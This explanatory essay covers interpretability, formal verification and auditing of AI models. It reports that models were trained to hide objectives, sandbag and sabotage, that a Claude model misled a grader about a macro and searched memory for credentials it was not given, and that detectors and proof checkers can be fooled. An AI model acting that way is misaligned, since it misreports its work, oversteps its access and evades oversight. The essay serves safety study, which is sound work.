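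*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports typical scores from a test of 100 random neurons, with ten activating and ten non-activating texts for each. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a small conventional model scored 0.565, while those in a transformer where only a few neurons can be active at once scored 0.866.

A score far above chance does not show that a description captures anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of many sizes and on copies of those models with randomised weights. In many settings, feature descriptions scored similarly for the trained and randomised models. This is probably because text itself has structure. Even random weights turn the same word into similar activations, so a feature can respond reliably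 to "river" in a model that has learned nothing about the word.

Descriptions of a random model's features may be accurate, but they don't explain how the model works because they don't cover what it does with those features. Anyone who tried to use them to prove a bound on the model's performance would discover this, since a random model predicts text no better than chance. Measuring the model's performance by sampling would help only if someone first used the descriptions to predict that performance, which the score doesn't require. A model that writes explanations can also produce false ones that score well.

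Heap and colleagues recommend routinely scoring a randomised network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines. Scoring a randomised network takes much less work than a proof and can be used to test other scores too. In causal abstraction, it showed that flexible mappings can fit networks that have learned nothing. But it can't detect an explanation that describes a trained network's usual behaviour well and leaves out a rare exception.

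## Failures in the statement, the input and the checking program

A proof would have exposed many of the wrong explanations that passed automatic scoring. Proofs also suit explanations that nobody reads, because people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a plan for controlling superhuman AI on this property.

### Trusting the checker instead of the author

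Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI may write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, but it may not write the proof checker. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, because each step has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. They point to a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only 300 lines long, which a person can read in an afternoon. Computer hardware would not run any powerful program that came without a valid proof. The AI's motives would then not matter, since even a superintelligence can't prove something false.

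People would keep responsibility for the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the programs people end up using will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and interpretability tools would turn these into ordinary code. ARC, by contrast, wants to analyse the network itself.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" claims that building systems we can prove safe is the only path to safety. Part of its argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. This is true, but the shortest proof may be far too long to find or store. Brute force could in principle prove the exact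 accuracy of a Max-of-20 network, which picks the largest of 20 numbers, but the computation is too large to run. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system has a flaw.

An older criticism is that such a proof holds within a mathematical theory, and its relevance to a real machine depends on assumptions about physics and the machine's surroundings, which may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts for this reason that "provably safe" AI is feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro partly accept this criticism. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when we treat a physical device as a computation, and building sensors whose readings are provably valid.

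*On Controllability of AI* also reports the view that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. That view now looks too pessimistic for ordinary software.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Gross, who led the work on Max-of-K, co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

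Nobody wrote the specifications by hand. The project started from existing fuzz tests, in which a short program called a harness feeds random data to a library to see if it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. Software compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Extra checks make the program crash if it misuses memory.
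2. Software combines this program with a formal description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant.
4. Rocq's kernel, the part that checks each step, accepts or rejects the proof.

If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. An AI could cheat by rewriting the library to do nothing, so that it never crashes. The project discouraged this by penalising patches and auditing all of them.

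A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. The total is about 180 million, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 17 years. Nobody has to, because the kernel checks every line, but people do have to know what the theorems cover:

| Covered | Not covered |
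|---|---|
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| The calls that the harness makes, in the order it makes them | Other ways of using the library |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | Wrong results that the harness doesn't check for |
| The program compiled for RISC-V, running a single thread | The same code compiled for another processor, or running several threads |
| The patched library, if Claude changed it | The version before the patch |

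The project proved such theorems for 239 harnesses. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the targets that the project could not prove, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Lim and colleagues object most to the second row. They illustrate it with a small library that opens a file, reads from it and closes it. The library should never read past the end of the file, but it compares the size of each request with the file's total size instead of the number of bytes left. Suppose a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then requests another 40. Only 24 bytes are left, but the library allows the request because 40 is less than 64, and it reads 16 bytes of memory that don't belong to the file. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the total size and the remaining size are the same. A proof that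 this harness never crashes would be correct, but the library would still have a bug that ordinary programs could trigger.

Lim and colleagues address this with a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions and can make any legal sequence of calls. They have built such harnesses for 29 libraries. An AI agent works out from the code and documentation which sequences are legal, and the researchers check the result. This makes it more important that the agent reads the rules correctly, because a harness that wrongly excludes a legal sequence could still hide a bug. Proofs about these harnesses are also harder because they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls. The researchers have released the harnesses as open challenges.

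A specification for a language model could have a similar gap if it covered only one reply to one prompt. It would not cover harm that builds up over a long conversation or through a series of actions that each look harmless.

### True theorems about the wrong thing

The formal description of the processor is also part of the statement, and it can contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (September 2026) describes a 1.6-million-line AI-written proof about 6,657 lines of code in xv6, a small operating system. While working on the proof, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal description of RISC-V. *SafeJIT* (2026), another proof about machine code, needed a correction to an automatic translation of that description, which was missing a pair of brackets. Without the brackets, every register for decimal numbers was 8 bits wide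 instead of 64, so a proof based on the uncorrected translation would have been about a processor that doesn't exist.

The xv6 theorem also leaves out properties that users would expect. It establishes that the system doesn't crash, but not that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't read another's data.

Even a very short statement can express the wrong claim. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) planted an error in a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, a popular proof assistant, subtraction of whole numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The altered statement requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of two primes gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even target from 6 upwards, although their sum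 equalled only one of the 999,998 targets Karazoupis tested. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, because the altered statement is true.

This error can be found by trying the statement on the number 20, without reading the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody has done so systematically.

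Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof it is supposed to confirm. This matters to mathematicians who want to know whether the written argument works. It matters less for a neural network's explanation because there would be no written argument for the formal one to match, though the formal statement would still have to be the right one.

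In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) also argues that proofs need no outside review, but that definitions, models of the machine and proof checkers do, because a mistake in any of them can invalidate a claim about all inputs. People used to assume that a verified system had a worthwhile specification, because verification took years and other experts examined the result. Keles thinks AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine. He is still optimistic about formal verification but wants people who call software "verified" to say which properties they verified.

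### A detector that the model can fool

People can understand and argue about a specification such as "the program never crashes". In ARC's scheme, the specification is that the catastrophe detector *C* rarely returns 1 on the outputs of the model *M*, for inputs from a distribution *D*. But *C* may itself consist of several language models, and the specification would then contain billions of weights that nobody can read. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to control the specification, but in this case people would control only the procedure that produced it.

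Training a model against a detector that it can fool makes the problem worse. Suppose one output in 1,000 is catastrophic and *C* recognises 99% of these, so *C* misses one catastrophe per 100,000 outputs. Developers then train *M* until *C* returns 1 only once in a trillion outputs, and a perfect estimator confirms this figure. If the training had no effect on the catastrophes that *C* misses, the real rate is still about one in 100,000, which is 10 million times the estimate. The real rate could be even higher, because the training rewards *M* equally for avoiding a catastrophe and for producing one that *C* misses.

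Better proofs and estimates don't help with this, because the figure of one in a trillion is correct. ARC's proposed remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection, still lacks a precise definition.

The distribution *D* also limits the claim. An expected value over *D* gives almost no weight to inputs that *D* rarely produces, whereas the theorems about libraries hold for every input up to a certain size. ARC's planned search for more dangerous distributions would widen the coverage only to the extent that it finds them.

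### Explanations that the estimator doesn't verify

A wrong explanation can only weaken the bound in a compact proof, but it can make a heuristic estimator give a wrong estimate. For example, the explanation π for the detector with three one-in-a-million conditions might falsely claim that two of the conditions can never hold together. If G accepts this claim, it estimates the catastrophe rate as 0. A proof checker would reject the claim because it has no proof.

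ARC thinks that G does not need to verify its explanation, at least when an explainer program produces the explanation while the network trains. Its first reason is that accuracy would be a property of the whole procedure. If someone proved that a certain explainer, following a certain kind of training, leads to accurate estimates on average over the random choices in training, that guarantee would cover its explanations without anyone checking each one.

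The second reason is that some facts have no short proof. Training might go through many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is, purely by luck, much higher than its structure suggests. An explainer that tracked training could record this, but G would need an enormous amount of computation to confirm it from the finished weights.

ARC's extreme case is a network that behaves like a random oracle, so that each choice of weights gives a completely different random function. Someone then picks the weights whose average output is furthest from 0.5. Suppose that the weights take up 1,000 bits and each input has 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion inputs. For typical weights, the average differs from 0.5 by about 0.0000005. For the most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible choices, the difference is about 37 times as large:

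√(2 × ln 2 × 1,000) ≈ 37

That makes it about 0.000018. There is no structure to describe, so π can only contain the average and a note that these weights are unusual. If G doesn't use this information and outputs 0.5, sampling becomes more accurate than G after about 800 million runs.

G would need roughly as many times more computing time as there are bits in the weights to keep up with sampling without relying on such claims. Here that means about 800 billion runs, enough to cover most of the possible inputs, so G could nearly compute the average by brute force. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the factor would be 16 billion, and a budget of a million runs would become 16 quadrillion. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to do this much computation.

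The first reason is sound but depends on a guarantee that nobody has. ARC's theorems cover networks with random weights, for which the explanation is empty. Until there is a similar result for trained networks, trust in an unverified explanation has to rest on tests of the explainer. The guarantee would also hold only on average over training runs, so it could fail for the one network a developer has. And it would apply only to the explainer's own output, so a regulator who received a model and its explanation from a company would have to run the explainer again. That requires a full record of the training and about as much computation as the training did.

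The second reason shows that G can't require every claim to be verified, but it could still verify many of them. In Hilton's circuit, a program can confirm all 23 bits of the explanation from the gates and wires. G could also compute each estimate twice, with and without the claims that it can't verify. In the example of the three conditions, the estimate would be 0 with the false claim and 10⁻¹⁸ without it, so a developer would know how much the estimate depended on the claim. Claims that lower the estimated failure rate deserve the most suspicion, because an error in one of them could hide a danger, while an error in a claim that raises the rate mostly wastes effort.

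### Bugs in proof checkers

All of this assumes that the checking program works correctly, but Lean's kernel has accepted an invalid proof. This happened less than eight months after Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that an AI's mistakes in writing proofs hardly matter, because the checker is small and itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it.

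On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Because a contradiction implies every statement, someone could have used the same bug to "prove" that any given network never fails. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug report.

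A second, independently written checker had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug that the developers had just fixed. The false proof happened to rely on both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the second bug.

Gross told Filan that he hoped to use proofs as a target that a search program can't game, but this works only if the search can't find bugs in the checker. A false proof that a network is 99% accurate would look like any other good result, so it would attract less attention than a disproof of a famous conjecture.

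Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical one-line proof as correct because of an error in a basic text-handling function. Ilunga found the error with an AI model, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Proof-carrying programs, which Tegmark and Omohundro want for AI, already have checkers. *Keel* (2026) presents one for small programs that run inside the core of an operating system. The researchers proved their checker correct, then tested it and an older checker on about 64 million proofs, many of them malformed. The new checker never crashed or hung. In the older checker, the tests found five of the bugs that the researchers list, including two that they had not found any other way.

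### Having a second program check the answer

Lean's developers responded to the kernel bug by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. Con-leche can check all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. The proof about con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. It was also checked by the official kernel, so the two kernels are not fully independent. The software that translates con-leche into machine code could also have bugs, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. They reasoned that the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

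Neural network verifiers, such as the tools that Hadad and colleagues used to find circuits, are large programs that search through many cases. A small checker can make it unnecessary to trust them if they also output a certificate, which is a record that proves the answer. For example, suppose a verifier has to show that no input satisfies all of these:

*x* ≤ 1
*y* ≤ 1
*x* + 2*y* ≥ 5

The certificate could be the two numbers 1 and 2. The checker multiplies the first line by 1 and the second by 2, then adds the results to get *x* + 2*y* ≤ 3. This contradicts the third line, so no such input exists. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the right multipliers, but checking them takes one multiplication per line and some addition. If the verifier has a bug and outputs the wrong numbers, the contradiction doesn't appear and the checker rejects the answer.

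In a ReLU network, this works once we fix which ReLUs are on, because the calculation is then linear. A complete certificate needs one such list for every on/off combination the verifier could not rule out more simply. Thirty ReLUs could have about a billion combinations, so the certificate may be far larger than the network even though the program that checks it is tiny.

A certificate can be wrong about a network if its checker ignores rounding. Computers often store a network's numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. If a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it again, an input of 1 should give 1, but the computer gives 0. A checker that uses exact fractions could correctly prove that the answer is 1, but the proof would be wrong about the network that people run. Trained networks seldom contain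 such large numbers, but small rounding errors can add up over many layers and can depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers. A verifier can allow for the largest possible error at each step, but this makes the bound looser. The library proofs avoid the problem by reasoning about the machine code.

Heuristic estimates are harder to protect, because no certificate can show that an estimate is close to the truth. A second program could confirm that G followed its rules, but people would still have to compare its estimates with known answers to learn whether the rules work. Bugs in estimation programs can also go unnoticed for a while, as did the one that Parulekar and Liu fixed in Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

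## What people learn by reading mechanisms and what is lost without it

Comparing an estimator's results with known answers can show people that it works, but not why a network behaves as it does. Someone who reads the mechanism might learn why. They might also notice a danger that nobody had specified, correct a specification, repair the model, apply what they learned to the next model, give a regulator reasons it can dispute, or catch a mistake in the checker. Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these possible benefits on language models. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models.

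### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

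All the teams could use behavioural tests and interpretability tools, and all but one could also search the training data. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team without the data failed, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on having samples of the data.

It is therefore hard to say how much interpretability contributed. The interpretability tool in the game was a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent given the same task won 13% of the time alone, and many agents pooling their findings won 42%. Interpretability tools and data searches were the key to winning, but agents failed if their sparse autoencoder had not been trained on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente,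 Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the tool may have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

The natural language autoencoder is a different tool, made of two modified copies of a language model. The first copy receives the activations at one position in a text and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and training rewards both copies for a close match. In a typical successful audit, an agent got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the descriptions of its activations mentioned known biases of reward models. Agents with this tool could succeed without seeing any training data.

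That is better evidence that reading internals can reveal something hidden, but it has weaknesses. The tool started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already been trained on the invented documents. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the documents were, did well without the tool and no better with it.

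### Auditors who got it wrong

The hidden-objective game had no innocent models, so the teams could not raise a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, but some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and accused all three harmless ones.

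Most of these mistakes came from reading the models' answers, not their mechanisms. The auditors also had probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but probes also falsely flagged models with odd habits, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret and trust. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models a little, and a single correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This removed the fault without anyone understanding it. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved harmless models too.

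AuditBench tests tools on a larger scale, with 56 target models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates each target and may submit ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made little difference on many others. One of these tools, meant to make the target more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

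Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent sometimes ignored the tool, could not tell useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. Human experts might do better, but good evidence does not guarantee that whoever reads it will draw the right conclusion.

### Problems that showed up inside Claude

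Developers publish system cards to report what they learned about a model before its release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several cases in which examining the model's internals showed something that its answers did not.

In one training task, the model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution and would have passed a test of the result. While the model was considering this, a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model here might teach it to ignore restrictions in general. Nobody had specified this danger in advance, although the researchers were looking for things like guilt.

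In another task, the model was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. A natural language autoencoder described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it, although the model had not written anything like this. An ordinary test could have caught the macro, but the description also gave evidence about why the model added the false statement.

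Reading a model's internals also affected how researchers interpreted test results. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos Preview showed signs of suspecting a test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so. The figure was about 0.3% in ordinary use inside the company. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion in an earlier version, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. The tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and researchers could not have learned this from a score based only on its answers.

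### From reading to repair

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to questions in English, and the cause was not clear from the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations and found that it represented the user as a Russian speaker very early, despite the English. In one prompt, this happened before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

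This is the clearest case in which reading led people to the cause of a fault. The researchers say it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to it, because they did not know what to ask. Anthropic also reports fixing some of the training problems it found by monitoring features in Mythos Preview, but does not say how many. On a much smaller scale, ARC used its analyses of tiny networks to build better ones by hand.

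Understanding a mechanism does not always make the repair obvious. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning the feature down reduced the searching, but so did turning it up, because the model then treated the search as dangerous and refused to continue. When Anthropic tried to work out why some bad behaviours had become more common during training, it could not link the changes to particular features, but a plain text search of the training data sometimes found examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

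It is less clear whether such lessons carry over to later models. An earlier study found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Researchers used this finding to decide where to look in Opus 4.6, where they could change the rhyme about half the time by altering the activations at the end of the previous line. Replacing those activations outright had worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 but did not in Opus 4.6. Nobody appears to have documented a case in which understanding a mechanism in one language model prevented a fault in the next.

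No one appears to have corrected a formal specification for a checker after reading a mechanism. The nearest cases are the bug in the file-deletion task and the tests that the model recognized as tests. In both, the reading showed that the task or test did not measure what its designers intended.

### Convincing readings that were wrong

A readable explanation can persuade people even when it is false. The two incompatible explanations of one network both seemed valid, and a natural language autoencoder's descriptions can also sound right but be wrong. For one passage about Korean history, the autoencoder named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about details.

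These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked in the same way, and their accuracy may be higher or lower. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, trusting claims that recur at several positions, and confirming important ones by other methods. For example, Opus 4.6 once ignored a faulty calculator's wrong answer and reported the right one without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method confirmed that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator.

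Features can mislead readers too. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt the model with the hidden objective from a publicly available one. They found a feature that was active whenever the new model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by recommending a film. This feature looks like the hidden objective, but in the original model it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the right answer.

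Even accurate readings cover little of a large model. A natural language autoencoder describes one layer at one position at a time, and can't show how the model combines information from different layers or what algorithm it follows. It writes about 500 tokens per position, so a text of 10,000 positions produces 5 million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read. The researchers consider the method impractical for texts much longer than this. In their study of test awareness, they sampled 50 positions from each transcript and sometimes missed a suspicion that the model had stated openly elsewhere. So people may never read most of a readable explanation, though a program might.

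### Text that a program can check but people should not believe

A natural language autoencoder also tests whether people can learn from an explanation that a program can check. The program's score is the share of the variation in the activations that the second copy recovers from the text. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect match. The score does not require the text to be true or even to make sense. In some early runs that did not start by teaching the first copy to write summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

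*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a direct test on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Normally, an AI model writes sensible guesses about what the network might be representing, and the autoencoder learns from these before the main training begins. For comparison, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on guesses that were deliberately false:

| First taught with | Score before main training | Score after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
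|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two had almost the same score, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Training for a better score had also made the first one less truthful. One likely reason for the similar scores is that the few true parts of the text account for most of the score. Both kinds of text usually quoted the last word correctly, and an autoencoder that had learned to describe only the end of the passage scored 0.67. The false claims may also carry information in a pattern that the second copy can decode but people can't.

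The experiment used one small model and judged claims by whether they fitted the text, not the network's computation. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more truthful and had a lower score, 0.61. Anthropic also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the result for Qwen shows that developers who select explanations by a program's score can't assume the explanations will stay readable or true. ARC avoids this problem by not asking for readable text, but people would not be able to learn directly from its explanations.

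### Reasons that a regulator could contest

No regulator or court appears to have based a published decision on a reading of a language model's mechanism. The sandbagging game is the closest test, because it had a referee. To win, the auditors had to name the right models and support each accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. One of the probes was right about a sandbagging model, but the auditors could not easily explain its output or show that it was reliable, which made it hard to use as evidence.

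An unread explanation would have the same weakness. Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ and a regulator doubts it. The regulator could contest the number by disputing the specification or the input distribution, running the software again, or submitting a further argument that changes the estimate. But the regulator could not ask whether the reason for the number makes sense, because nobody would know the reason. According to ARC, people who sample infer that a reason exists "without learning anything about the reason". Under ARC's plan, a program would have the reason, but people who saw only its estimate would know no more about the reason than if they had sampled.

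### Checking the checker

The best example of a person correcting an automatic check involves reading behaviour, not mechanisms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with a summary and average scores for each model. The summaries and averages exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

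The automated auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. A better rule for combining the scores might have caught the other two saboteurs without human help, but someone had to notice that the old rule was failing. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, and one wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was sabotage.

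Reading explanations can likewise show that a score is misleading. The autoencoder whose claims were almost all implausible looked fine until somebody compared its text with the passage it was supposed to describe. If people couldn't read the explanations, they could only test the checker against known answers. Such tests can show that the checker fails, but they give fewer clues about why.

### How much people need to understand

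ARC wants an algorithm, not a person, to understand the whole network. Others want a complete account that people can read. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, hope tools will turn what neural networks learn into ordinary code. A more pragmatic approach uses partial readings that help with a particular task. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 calls interpretability methods "practical tools" in its assessment of the model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use readings to suggest hypotheses that other methods then test.

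The pragmatic approach has the best record so far. Researchers used it to find the bad training examples and the model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, without needing a complete account of the model. But it offers no assurance about the parts nobody read. A natural language autoencoder might also miss anything that a model can't put into words. For example, a model may be unable to describe the trigger for its own backdoor even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations.

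This argument supports a more complete account, but it does not settle whether people or programs should understand it. ARC failed to explain a network with 432 parameters, which makes it less likely that people can fully understand much larger ones. That failure does not yet support ARC's alternative, because no program has fully explained the network either.

### Asking questions about an unread explanation

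People might not need to read an explanation if a program could answer their questions about it. Activation oracles already do this for activations. They are language models trained to answer questions such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" In AuditBench, agents with an activation oracle did better than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%. For a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name.

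A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess yes because the question mentions Russian. A description that mentions Russian without anyone having asked is stronger evidence. The method also requires people to think of the question first, which they could not do in the Russian case.

A formal explanation might let people question a network more reliably, because a checker could compute the answers. Suppose an explanation lists a million relations between parts of a catastrophe detector. A program could remove each relation in turn, recompute the estimated failure rate, and show people the hundred relations whose removal changed it most. A common cause that raised the estimate from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹ would be near the top of the list, and someone could then find out what it was. Nobody has tried this on a language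 model, because no one has such an explanation for one.

Anthropic read selectively when it monitored Mythos Preview. It flagged only transcripts in which a chosen feature was unusually active, had Claude sort them into groups, and read the most worrying groups. This saves a lot of time, but people see only what the selection rule picks out. Reading the hundred most important relations in an explanation would not help much if the risk came from thousands of small ones, or if the explanation left out the relation that mattered.

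### Losses that software could make good

Software could in principle take over much of the repair work. Developers could train a model to lower an estimated failure rate without knowing what causes the failures, much as one demonstration removed the sandbagging. They could also rerun the explaining software on each new model instead of applying lessons from earlier ones. A second checker and tests with known answers could replace some of the human checking. None of these substitutes has worked yet with an unread explanation of a large model, but none of them requires a human reader.

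A program can miss a danger that nobody specified. It could estimate how often a model empties files that it can't delete, but only if somebody asks for that estimate. Whether emptying the files counts as disobedience also depends on what the developers wanted, which is not written in the weights. If a program selects episodes for people to read, they can catch some of these dangers, because a person can judge an episode without understanding the whole network. They can still miss others, because somebody has to decide in advance what the program should select.

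Part of the loss for regulators and courts is also inherent. When a decision depends only on whether a failure rate is below a limit, being able to repeat and challenge the calculation may be enough. When it depends on why a model acted as it did, for example whether it misled a user on purpose, people need a reason they can understand and dispute, which an estimate does not provide.
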